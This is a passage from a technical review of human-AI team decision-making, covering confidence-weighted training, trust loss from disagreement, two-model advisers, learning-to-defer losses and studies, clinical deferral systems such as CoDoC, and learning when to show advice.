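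The weighted model was 6 points less accurate alone, but teams using it were 7 points more accurate (p < 0.001). The rows for dogs and low-confidence images show why. On those images, the weighted model was about 10 points better and the team gained 8 or 9 points. The two groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the model, so the training caused the gain.

The experiment can't show that adding people improved on the best model alone. The team using the weighted model scored 75%, higher than either the people or the weighted model alone, which meets the definition of complementarity. But the standard model scored 73% by itself, and with about 1,170 answers in each group, the sampling error on the 75% is at least 2.5 points either way.

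The researchers also stopped training early, at a target accuracy of 65%, close to what people achieved in the pilot. Fully trained networks of this kind become extremely accurate on these images, which leaves nothing for people to add. In further simulations with other stopping points, the weighted model kept its advantage, though the size of the gain varied. The experiment fairly represents tasks where the best available model is about as good as the user. Image classification with ten classes is no longer such a task, and weighting matters less as a model becomes able to get every kind of case right.

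The weighted model was much worse on objects, at 63% against 86%, yet people did slightly better with it. Mahmood and colleagues call this gain insignificant in their text but mark it as significant at p < 0.001 in their results table. A rough calculation from the rounded figures, assuming equal groups and independent answers, gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the text is probably right. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object images are hard too, and that the weighted model helped with those. But when they split the images by predicted confidence, people had the same 4-point gain in the high-confidence half, where the weighted model was 21 points worse. The gain could be due to chance, or people may have become more careful after seeing the model misidentify something as easy to recognize as a church.

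### When contradiction loses trust

If a model is wrong about churches, people might also stop taking its advice about terriers. The weighting method assumes this doesn't happen, because it treats a person who is unsure as taking the model's advice regardless of how it has performed before.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had already tested how agreement affects reliance. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. The first 20 cases were ones a pilot group had felt sure about. The researchers set the model's predictions to agree with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Everyone then saw the same predictions on 10 cases that people felt unsure about. Among 301 participants who got no information about the model's accuracy,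 those who had seen more agreement followed the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, 466 people saw the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before continuing. The accuracy affected their reliance, and the earlier agreement had no significant effect. A third experiment, which again gave no accuracy figure, found that disagreement on cases where people were sure lowered reliance only if the agreements had also come on such cases. People seem to use agreement as a substitute for a track record when they have no better information.

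Amin and colleagues added this effect to the threshold model, using the assumption described in the previous section that an unsure person adopts the model's answer with probability $r$, the share of sure cases on which the model agrees with them. If $d=1-r$ is the share on which it disagrees, the team loss is

$$L_{\text{team}} = L_{\text{sure}}(\text{person}) + L_{\text{unsure}}(\text{model}) + \big[L_{\text{unsure}}(\text{person})-L_{\text{unsure}}(\text{model})\big]\,d.$$

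The developer can't change the first term. The second is the error that would remain on unsure cases if the person always took the advice. The third is the error added by lost trust, which equals the model's advantage over the person on unsure cases multiplied by the share of advice the person now ignores.

The trust effect nearly eliminates model B's advantage on the hundred cases. This calculation assumes that the person is sure on the 50 easy cases and unsure on the 50 hard ones, that each case has two possible answers, and that the person's and the model's mistakes are independent. The person is right on 90% of the easy cases. Model A is right on 80% of them, so the two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Model B is right on 60%, so it agrees with the person on 58%. The person then takes A's advice on 74% of the hard cases and B's on 58%, and the team gets 81.1 cases right with A and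 81.6 with B, compared with 85 and 90 without the trust effect. If B were right on only 55% of the easy cases, the team would do worse with B than with A.

Because of the third term, disagreement also does more harm as the model gets more helpful. Each percentage point of lost agreement means 0.15 fewer correct decisions with A and 0.2 fewer with B, because B's advice helps more on the hard cases.

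This formula is probably too steep. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, people and the model actually agreed on 45% of the cases where people were sure in the low-agreement group, and on 90% in the high-agreement group. By the formula, when the model's answer differed from their own, people should have adopted it 45% of the time in the low group and 90% in the high group. The measured difference was 0.49 standard deviations. A share between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so the gap was at most about 25 percentage points.

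The WoofNette experiment fits it even less well. The pilot figures imply that people agreed with the standard model on roughly three quarters of the objects and with the weighted model on a little over half, so they should have relied less on the weighted model. The team's accuracy on dogs suggests they relied on it more. People identified 46% of dogs correctly alone and 55% with the standard model, which is right 61% of the time, so they must have adopted its answer on about 60% of dog images. The same calculation for the weighted model gives 72%. These estimates are crude, since the pilot used different images and people may have adopted right answers more often than wrong ones. Participants also saw only 18 images each, so they had little time to lose trust.

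### Agreement against help

If people do stop listening to a model that contradicts them, one model has two jobs that can conflict. On sure cases it should match the person, mistakes included, and on unsure cases it should be right. Amin and colleagues measure the conflict with the gradients of the two aims. Let $L_a(\theta)$ be the disagreement on sure cases for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $L_c(\theta)$ its prediction loss on unsure ones. Take a very small step in the direction that reduces disagreement fastest. The loss on unsure cases then rises, per unit of disagreement removed, by

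$$\mathcal{T}(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla L_c(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_a(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_a(\theta)\rVert^2}.$$

Near the model that agrees best with people, little disagreement is left to remove, so the denominator approaches zero and the sacrifice needed for each further gain in agreement grows without limit. The conflict is also worse when people are less accurate on the cases they feel sure about. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, raising the model's accuracy on those cases by one point raises agreement by only $2\alpha-1$ points, where $\alpha$ is the person's accuracy on them. That is 0.8 points at $\alpha=0.9$ and zero at $\alpha=0.5$.

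The researchers conclude that one model is not enough. This result depends on the two gradients pointing in opposite directions. That happens in a small model that has to draw one boundary for both kinds of case, but it may not happen in a model with the capacity to treat the two kinds differently.

### Two models behind one adviser

The proposed remedy is to train two models and show the person one recommendation at a time. The agreeing model learns to reproduce people's own answers, with training weight $\hat C_i$ to focus it on cases where people feel sure. The helping model learns the correct answers with weight $1-\hat C_i$, as Mahmood and colleagues do. Ideally the system would show the agreeing model's answer whenever this person feels sure, but it can't observe how sure they feel. So, as a shortcut, Amin and colleagues show the answer of whichever model is more confident.

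They prove that the shortcut comes within a small margin of the ideal. One condition of the proof is that the agreeing model is at least as confident as the helping one on every case where the person feels sure, which is close to assuming that the routing works. They also prove a lower bound on the gain over the best single model, using a simpler objective that adds up the two aims. The bound is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of sure cases, so it is largest when sure and unsure cases are equally common. Simulations with invented college applicants showed the same pattern.

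The main test used WoofNette and simulated people. The researchers generated their answers from the patterns of mistakes in the earlier pilot, drew each threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8, and used the trust formula to determine reliance. The simulated person scored 65.1% alone.

| Adviser | Standalone accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
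| Helping model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained on the trust-based team loss ("behavior-aware") | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, routed by the person's true confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, routed by their own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model system gave the best team result, 75.1%, which was 6 points ahead of the standard model. But the system alone was right on 82.6% of the images, so adding the simulated person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The team therefore did not achieve complementarity, and anyone free to choose would have let the system decide. Where a person must make the final decision, the 75.1% is the relevant figure.

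The comparison with the single models is also uneven. The researchers again stopped training near 65% accuracy to leave room for people to contribute. Each of the two models ended up around that level, but together they reached 82.6%, which removed most of that room. Some of the gain probably comes from having a much more accurate adviser. A standard model trained to about 83% would be a fairer comparison. Routing by the models' own confidence even beat routing by the person's true confidence, as one would expect if part of the gain came from ordinary ensembling, which here means picking the more confident of two classifiers.

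The single models are the better test of the trust term because they were held to similar limits. Training on the trust-based loss gave a team accuracy of 70.9%, against 70.0% for the helping model, which ignores trust. Including trust in training therefore added less than a point, even though the simulated people lost trust exactly as the formula prescribes. With real people, the WoofNette experiment found a 7-point gain from confidence weighting. Here the helping model beat the standard one by only 0.8 points, but the two results are hard to compare directly because the helping model was weaker than the earlier weighted model.

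### Agreeing with people's mistakes

When the agreeing model was the only adviser, the team scored 60.7% (see the table), worse than the simulated person scored alone. The simulated person trusted the model because it agreed with them, then followed it on cases where it was no help.

The two-model system is meant to prevent this by bringing in the helping model on unsure cases. In the reliance model, copying people's mistakes on sure cases does no harm, because the person would have kept the wrong answer anyway. In practice, though, the system estimates from the image how sure people in general will be, so a less confident user can receive a copied mistake as advice and adopt it. Someone who was already fairly sure of the wrong answer may also become surer. This is an extreme form of the double counting that Kong and colleagues modelled, because the model learned its answer from people.

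A model's agreement with its user also stops being informative once a developer trains for it. Lu and Yin think people judge a model's competence by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure, because they assume they are right in those cases. This works tolerably well when the model reached its answers independently. In the two-model system, the agreement comes from a model that imitates the user, but it leads the user to trust a different model, whose competence they have had no chance to judge. Lu and Yin warn that people with biases they don't know about will rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that could correct them.

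Their second experiment suggests that telling people how accurate the model is would be a more honest remedy. A single overall figure would understate the value of a weighted model, which is 67% accurate overall but 71% on dogs and 63% on objects, so people would need a separate figure for each kind of case. Even well-judged trust doesn't guarantee a large gain. When Kong and colleagues simulated a decision rule with calibrated trust, it recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

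Neither weighting nor the two-model system does much about mistakes people make confidently. In the WoofNette pilot, people were right on only 72% of the images in the higher-confidence group. The weighting method gives these images little weight, and the agreeing model learns to repeat people's errors. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) proposes that in some cases the AI could play devil's advocate and question the person's judgement, to make them think again. Under the trust formula, every such challenge would reduce the person's reliance on the AI in other cases.

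People may tolerate being contradicted better than the formula assumes. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They most often chose to ask the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it 40% of the time, about 8 points more than an adviser that matched them on both. The preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, including letting one act for them. These dilemmas have no correct answer, and choosing whom to ask isn't the same as following the advice, so the finding applies only loosely to image labels. If it does apply, a model could keep people's trust by giving reasons they accept for an answer they didn't expect. The risk is that explanations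 can make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is correct, as Park and colleagues note from earlier work.

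## Learning which cases to hand to a person

With deferral, the developer doesn't have to guess when a person will take advice, but the system needs a rule for assigning each case to the model or the person. The hundred cases in the first section had labels showing which were easy for people. Real cases have no such labels, so the system has to learn the rule from past decisions.

### From rejecting cases to deferring them

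The older idea is the reject option, which *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. The model can decline a case for a fixed penalty $c$, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. It should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds $c$, so with a penalty of 0.2 it answers only when it is at least 80% confident. The rule is the same regardless of who receives the declined cases.

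This method works badly with model A, which is right on 80% of both the easy and the hard cases. If it accurately reports 80% confidence on every case, it declines everything when the penalty for declining is below 0.2 and nothing when the penalty is above 0.2, so no penalty sends only the easy cases to the person. With model B, any penalty between 0.1 and 0.4 produces the right split, but only because B happens to be weak where the person is strong.

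Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the person's own loss on the case. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the system hands case $i$ to the person and 0 if the model answers, with $m(x_i)$ the model's answer and $p_i$ the person's. The training objective is

$$\sum_i \Big[(1-q_i)\,\ell(m(x_i),y_i) + q_i\,\ell(p_i,y_i) + q_i\,c\Big].$$

If the person's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the reject option. Otherwise the two can lead to different decisions. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. A reject rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

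The experiments used a second classifier, trained with information withheld from the model, in place of a human decision-maker such as a doctor or judge. On records of criminal defendants, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently. The stand-in was wrong on 24% of cases and the model on 29%. To imitate an inconsistent judge, the researchers then flipped the stand-in's answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both, mostly by handing over the cases of older defendants, on which the stand-in remained reliable.

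### A predictor that can neglect some cases

*Learning to Complement Humans* trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, with a fractional $q$. The direct version of its loss adds up two separate losses. The blended version, which trained more smoothly, mixes the two answers first and then scores the mixture:

$$\ell\big(q\,p+(1-q)\,m(x),\;y\big)+c\,q.$$

Here $p$ assigns probability 1 to the answer the person gave. Suppose $\ell$ is log-loss, the person is right and $q$ is 0.9. If the model's probability on the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the mixture's falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, and the loss rises by about 0.04. If $q$ were 0, the same drop would raise the loss by about 1.6. Training therefore does very little to improve the predictor on that case, and a model with limited capacity can use that capacity on other cases.

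The discount disappears if the person is wrong. The mixture then puts $(1-q)\,m$ on the correct answer, and a fall in $m$ from 0.5 to 0.1 adds the full 1.6 to the loss whatever $q$ is. So under log-loss the predictor can neglect the cases that the person takes and gets right, but it still has to learn the ones the person gets wrong. The direct version discounts every handed-over case by a factor of $1-q$, whether or not the person is right.

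When the system is in use, it must either hand over a whole case or keep it. It consults the person if $q$ exceeds $(1-q)$ times the model's highest probability. For example, if $q=0.45$ and the model is 70% sure, the system consults the person because 0.45 exceeds $0.55 \times 0.70 = 0.385$, even though $q$ is below one half.

A second design in the same paper estimates the value of information, or how much asking the person should improve the decision. It uses three models: one predicts the right answer from the case, one predicts what the person will say, and one predicts the right answer from both the case and the person's reply. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct. If the first model gives one answer a 70% probability, the system will follow the person's reply and be right 90% of the time. Asking is therefore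 worth 0.2, and the system asks if the penalty for asking is lower than that. If the first model gives one answer a 95% probability, that outweighs the person's 90% accuracy, so asking is worth nothing because the system will keep its answer even when the person disagrees.

In the ordinary, staged version, the developer trains the three models separately and then applies this arithmetic. In the jointly trained version, the developer replaces each "pick the best option" step with a smooth average weighted toward the best option, scores the outcome with the blended loss, and adjusts all three models at once. The developer also recalibrates the models periodically, because the arithmetic needs probabilities that match observed frequencies.

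In the value-of-information design, the system may overrule the person it has consulted, so the design is not quite deferral. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) goes further and feeds the expert's reply into a second, enriched model, which gives the answer.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The researchers tested both designs on recorded answers from Galaxy Zoo, a project that asks volunteers to sort images of galaxies, here into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the person's answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. There were 10,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. The score was the classification error plus a penalty for consulting the person, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.2.

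For single-layer value-of-information models, joint training lowered this loss by 21.8% to 73.3% compared with staged training, and by 38.9% on average. For two-layer models the average gain was about 9%, and at some prices joint training was slightly worse. (The paper's text says 10–15%, but its results table doesn't support that as a typical figure.) The paper concludes that joint training matters most when model capacity is limited. But for the simpler blended-loss models on the same galaxies, the gains were 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

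The second dataset, CAMELYON16, contains images of lymph-node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer. A pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct diagnoses, and a panel working under realistic time pressure provided the human answers. Only 127 images had panel answers. The gains were small, up to 10% for one-layer value-of-information models and around 2% or less for two-layer ones. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer raised the largest gain to 4.8% for two-layer models and to 10% for the blended-loss models, which had previously tied.

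Joint training shifted the model's errors toward cases that the pathologists handled well. A decision tree fitted to the pathologists' errors placed 68% of them in a region with only 10% of the cases. The separately trained model had an error rate of 0.29 in that region, and the jointly trained model made no errors there. In exchange, the jointly trained model did worse in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. Total loss fell by only 2%. The improvement from 0.29 to zero amounts to roughly four images, since 10% of the 127 images is about 13. Not all of the value-of-information comparisons on this dataset were statistically significant.

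### Deferral as an extra answer

The blended loss works in practice, but minimizing it is not guaranteed to minimize the team's errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced a loss that has this guarantee. The true objective is the number of cases in which whoever decides, the model or the person, is wrong. Like counted utility, it has no gradient, so they built a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimize.

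They treat "defer" as one more class. A classifier with ten possible answers gets eleven outputs, and the usual softmax function turns these into positive shares $o_k$ that add up to 1. For a case with correct answer $y$ and human answer $p$, the loss is

$$-\log o_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[p=y]\,\log o_{\text{defer}}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[p=y]$ equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. If the person was wrong, the loss is ordinary log-loss on the correct answer. If the person was right, training pushes up the shares of both the correct answer and "defer", but the shares have a fixed total, so raising one leaves less for the other. The system hands over a case when "defer" has the largest share.

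Take an X-ray with three possible diagnoses. Among cases that look like this one, the diagnoses are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the radiologist is right 70% of the time. Over 100 such cases, the loss rewards the three diagnoses 60, 30 and 10 times and rewards "defer" 70 times, which makes 170 rewards. A sum of logarithms weighted like this is lowest when each output's share matches its share of the rewards:

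| Output | Rewards per 100 cases | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis 1 | 60 | 0.353 |
| Diagnosis 2 | 30 | 0.176 |
| Diagnosis 3 | 10 | 0.059 |
| Defer | 70 | 0.412 |

"Defer" has the largest share, so the radiologist gets the case and the team is right 70% of the time instead of 60%. If the radiologist were right only half the time, the total would be 150, diagnosis 1 would have a share of 0.4 and "defer" 0.333, and the model would answer. The case always goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

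The general form of this result is called consistency. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, leads to the same decisions as minimizing the team's true error. Mozannar and Sontag note that, under these assumptions, the best predictor is the same one a developer would want without deferral.

Real models have limited capacity, so the researchers added a setting $\alpha$ that reduces the weight of the answer term on cases the person got right, much as Mahmood and colleagues later reduced the weight of cases where people are sure. Lowering $\alpha$ frees capacity for the cases the person got wrong, but it biases the comparison between the model and the person. At $\alpha=0$, the model's answers are rewarded only when the person is wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on some type of case and the person is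 right 40% of the time, regardless of which answer is correct. In 100 such cases, "defer" is rewarded 40 times and the model's best answer only 36 times, so the system would hand these cases to the less accurate person.

The sacrifice can still make the team more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials on synthetic data with two groups of cases, using linear models and a simulated expert who was good at one group. With $\alpha=0$, the team was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than with a staged method, which trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately and deferred to the expert when the expert model was more confident than the classifier. The advantage disappeared when $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 1.

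For a more realistic test, they used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated an annotator by drawing answers from the labels that about fifty crowdworkers had given each image. The simulated annotator was right on 95.2% of images. Their system reached 96.3% accuracy and the staged method 95.1%, but their system passed 48% of the images to the annotator, more than twice the staged method's 21%. With even a modest penalty for each consultation, the staged method would have scored higher.

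### Known faults and their repairs

Adding a cost for consulting the person makes the loss prone to underfitting. In Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, each option's weight is the highest cost among all the options minus that option's own cost. Suppose there are ten possible answers and consulting the person costs 0.1. On a case the person gets wrong, deferring costs 1.1, a wrong answer from the model costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.1 and each of the nine wrong answers gets 0.1, so almost half of the total weight goes to wrong answers. With 100 possible answers, the correct one gets only a tenth of the total. The loss therefore trains the predictor to spread probability over wrong answers in the cases where the person is no help.

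Staged training avoids this. The developer trains the predictor with ordinary log-loss, fixes it, and then learns only the rule for handing over cases. The best rule for a fixed model is a version of Chow's rule, which hands over a case if the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by at least the penalty for asking. Staged training also has a practical advantage, since retraining a large pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. Their method also lets the developer change how often the system defers without full retraining.

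Staged training gives the predictor no chance to specialize. In Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example, the entire gain came from specialization. In the lymph-node experiment, with two layers of 50 units, joint training improved on staged training by only 0.03% on average. For a large modern model, the loss from staging is probably closer to the lymph-node figure, although joint training can also help when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a programmed expert, Mozannar and Sontag's single network reached 70%, compared with 62% for the staged method, which had to train two networks.

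Miscalibration affects the probabilities a user might want to read off the system. At the optimum, the person's chance of being right equals $o_{\text{defer}}/(1-o_{\text{defer}})$, which for the X-ray gives 0.412/0.588, or 70%. But a trained network can produce a "defer" share of 0.6, for which the formula gives a 150% chance. Mao describes two fixes: a one-versus-all loss, which treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question, and an altered softmax that yields valid probabilities.

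A consistent loss can also give poor results when the model's capacity is limited. Even if some predictor and rule within that capacity would make no errors together, minimizing the extra-class loss may not find such a pair. Minimizing the loss in *Who Should Predict?* is guaranteed to find one, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved the same property for a family of losses that cover several experts.

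With several experts, the system needs one "defer" output for each, which worsens the competition between outputs. If three people are each right on 80% of a kind of case, their outputs together earn 240 rewards per 100 cases, so even an answer that is certainly correct gets a share of only 100/340, or 29%. Experts also have limited working hours, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each one receives. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a fixed language model shares work with experts who have limited capacity, so the downside of handing over a case depends on the state of the system. That system learns while it runs, but only from the cases it hands over, because nobody checks the others.

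Another repair fills in missing data about the experts. According to *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a fraud-detection dataset, most methods need a prediction from every expert on every training case, which is often unrealistic. Mozannar and Sontag's loss requires only a record of whether the person was right, so they trained a model to predict that from 5,000 labelled images and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a similar method that generated usable synthetic answers from only a few human answers per class. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends the idea to a population of experts, using only a few past decisions from each.

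### When the person changes

All these methods treat the person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine of the crowdworkers who labeled CIFAR-10 images lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second half of their session, even though they had passed the attention checks.

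The remedy keeps the extra-class loss but lets the "defer" output depend on time. One version learns a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and feeds it whether the person was right on the last case they handled. The system therefore hands over fewer cases as the person tires. The recurrent version was tested on sequences of 50 images with three simulated annotators, whose accuracy followed the curves of three real ones. It raised team accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%.

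Most of that came from training on the same decline. Withholding all feedback on the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered somewhat more when the person's performance suddenly fell below their usual curve. But Mou and colleagues point out that a system can't detect someone's recovery once it has almost stopped consulting them.

They also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three annotators in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated ones, although 200 answers are too few to distinguish the smallest from zero. This is a better test than most in the field, because real answers also depend on which images a person finds difficult. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which experts come and go and their skills change, but it creates the experts' specialities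 by adding artificial noise to the recorded labels.

Fatigue would happen without deferral, but deferral can also change a person's accuracy because it decides which cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, only 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the systems handed over about 10% of all images, that included 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

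The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each, chosen from those a deferral system had handed off, with either a balanced or a lopsided mix of the two classes. People who saw a lopsided mix were less accurate on whichever class was more common. Exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice exams. If so, the person's chance of being right depends on the deferral rule, although every formula above treats that chance as fixed when deriving the rule. A developer would have to measure it again once the system is running.

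### Who played the person

The experiments that support these training methods mostly lack people. Here is where the human answers came from:

| Work | Source of the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | A second classifier |
| *Learning to Complement Humans* | Recorded labels from volunteers and pathologists |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Programmed experts; recorded crowd labels in one experiment |
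| *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* | A programmed team |
| *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* | Ten programmed experts |
| *To Ask or Not to Ask* | A small decision tree; recorded expert answers |
| Mao and colleagues | Programmed experts with set specialities |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Programmed experts; recorded crowd labels with added noise |
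| Mou and colleagues | Simulated experts; replayed answers of three annotators |

Eight of the nine studies used simulated experts for at least some results, and four used no other kind. A simulated expert that is always right on five classes and guesses on the rest is far easier to model than a radiologist. Recorded human labels are better but have a different problem. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes a common benchmark with 30 annotators per image, in which the majority vote counts as the correct label and a randomly chosen annotator's label stands in for the person's decision. Because the annotator can change from image to image, the system learns the habits of the group rather than those of one person.

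Live tests are fewer, and their results are less uniform. *AI, Meet Human* reports one user study in which people performed better when an AI delegated to them than either they or the AI did alone, and they were also more satisfied than when they worked by themselves. This is evidence that deferral can produce complementarity with real participants, but the study by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that it depends on which cases the system sends them.

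### Clinical decisions

CoDoC, from Google's researchers, has the strongest link to real professional work. It learns when to use an existing diagnostic model's result and when to rely on clinicians, without changing the model. Training requires only the model's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses, so a hospital could fit it without access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that on a large UK mammography dataset, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the British practice of two readers and an arbitrator, at the same rate of missed cancers, and would have cut clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with only three of five commercial models.

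Google DeepMind describes these medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians' opinions were real, but they were already on file when CoDoC chose among them. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar division of labour for staging liver scarring from scans. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognizing early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% across its internal and external test sets.

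In a prospective trial, clinicians would assess the cases the system actually defers. Breast-screening readers now see mostly healthy scans. The deferred cases would include more ambiguous scans and probably more cancers, and the readers would know that the system had deferred them because they were hard. Readers could be more or less accurate on these cases than in the old records, and the 25% and 66% figures depend on their accuracy being about the same.

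## Learning when to give advice and when to stay silent

When a person has to make every decision, the system can still choose which cases to advise on. Developers can train the rule that makes this choice without changing the model that produces the recommendations.

### The effect of showing the advice

The rule needs an estimate of how much the person's chance of being right on case $x$ would change if the advice appeared:

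$$\Delta(x)=P(\text{right}\mid x,\ \text{advice shown})-P(\text{right}\mid x,\ \text{advice withheld}).$$

The system should show advice where $\Delta$ is positive, or large enough to justify the time it takes to read.

Suppose that advice changes nothing when it matches the person's own answer. Only disagreements then count. Let $g$ be the chance that the model is right and the person wrong, and $b$ the chance of the reverse. Let $s_g$ and $s_b$ be the shares of those disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. Then

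$$\Delta = g\,s_g - b\,s_b.$$

In the hundred cases from the first section, the person is right on 90% of the easy ones and model A on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then in every 100 easy cases both are right on 72, where the advice adds nothing, and both are wrong on 2. The model could correct the person on 8 and mislead them on 18. Someone who switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements gains 4 cases and loses 9, so the advice lowers their accuracy by 5 points. In every 100 hard cases, the model could correct the person on 40 and mislead them on 10, so switching at the same rate raises accuracy by 15 points.

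This person gets 75 of the hundred cases right if the system always shows model A's answers, and 77.5 if it shows nothing on the easy cases. With model B, the same change raises the score from 72.5 to 80, so selective advice makes B the better choice even for someone who can't tell the easy cases from the hard ones.

Silence is less useful for people who can tell good advice from bad. On the easy cases, model A's advice helps anyone who accepts right corrections more than 2.25 times as often as wrong ones (18 divided by 8). A person who accepts 90% of the right corrections and 10% of the wrong ones gains about 5 points, even though the model is less accurate than they are. There is a hint of this skill in the ChatBench data. Kong and colleagues simulated a decision rule that used only the person's confidence and the model's record on each question. With Llama, the rule scored 1.4 points below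 the real participants, who could also read the model's reasoning.

If a person switches at the same rate $s$ whether the advice is right or wrong, the formula reduces to $s(m-a)$, where $m$ is the model's accuracy on this kind of case and $a$ is the person's. A system that abstains when the model's confidence is low uses only $m$, as the reject option does. If the model's confidence is 90% and the person would be right 97% of the time, that system shows advice that lowers accuracy by $7s$ points. If the model's confidence is 60% and the person would be right 40% of the time, it withholds advice that would raise accuracy by $20s$ points.

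### Learning the rule from past decisions

To estimate $\Delta$, a developer needs decisions made with and without advice on similar cases. Ordinary logs can be misleading. For example, if doctors consult an AI mainly about difficult patients, the advice will look harmful because those cases are harder. Randomizing which cases get advice avoids this problem. The developer can also ask people to answer both before and after seeing the advice, which gives two answers for the same case, but committing to a first answer may change how people respond to the advice.

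*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) uses the task of estimating the risk that a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release. It builds on an earlier experiment in which people always saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final estimate worse.

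The rule is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on 6,250 unaided estimates by 250 people. Its inputs are the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate. Each example was labeled "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do. The rule therefore predicts whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person, which corresponds to the sign of $m-a$, but doesn't account for how the person will respond to advice.

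In a test of the rule, 1,096 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each assessed 50 defendants. They always gave their own estimate first, and the groups differed in which cases the algorithm's estimate then appeared.

| When advice appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
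| When the learned rule chose (37% of cases) | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic measure and 0.60 on the linear one. People with the learned rule did better than people who always saw advice, but by only 0.011 on the quadratic measure, which is a proper scoring rule.

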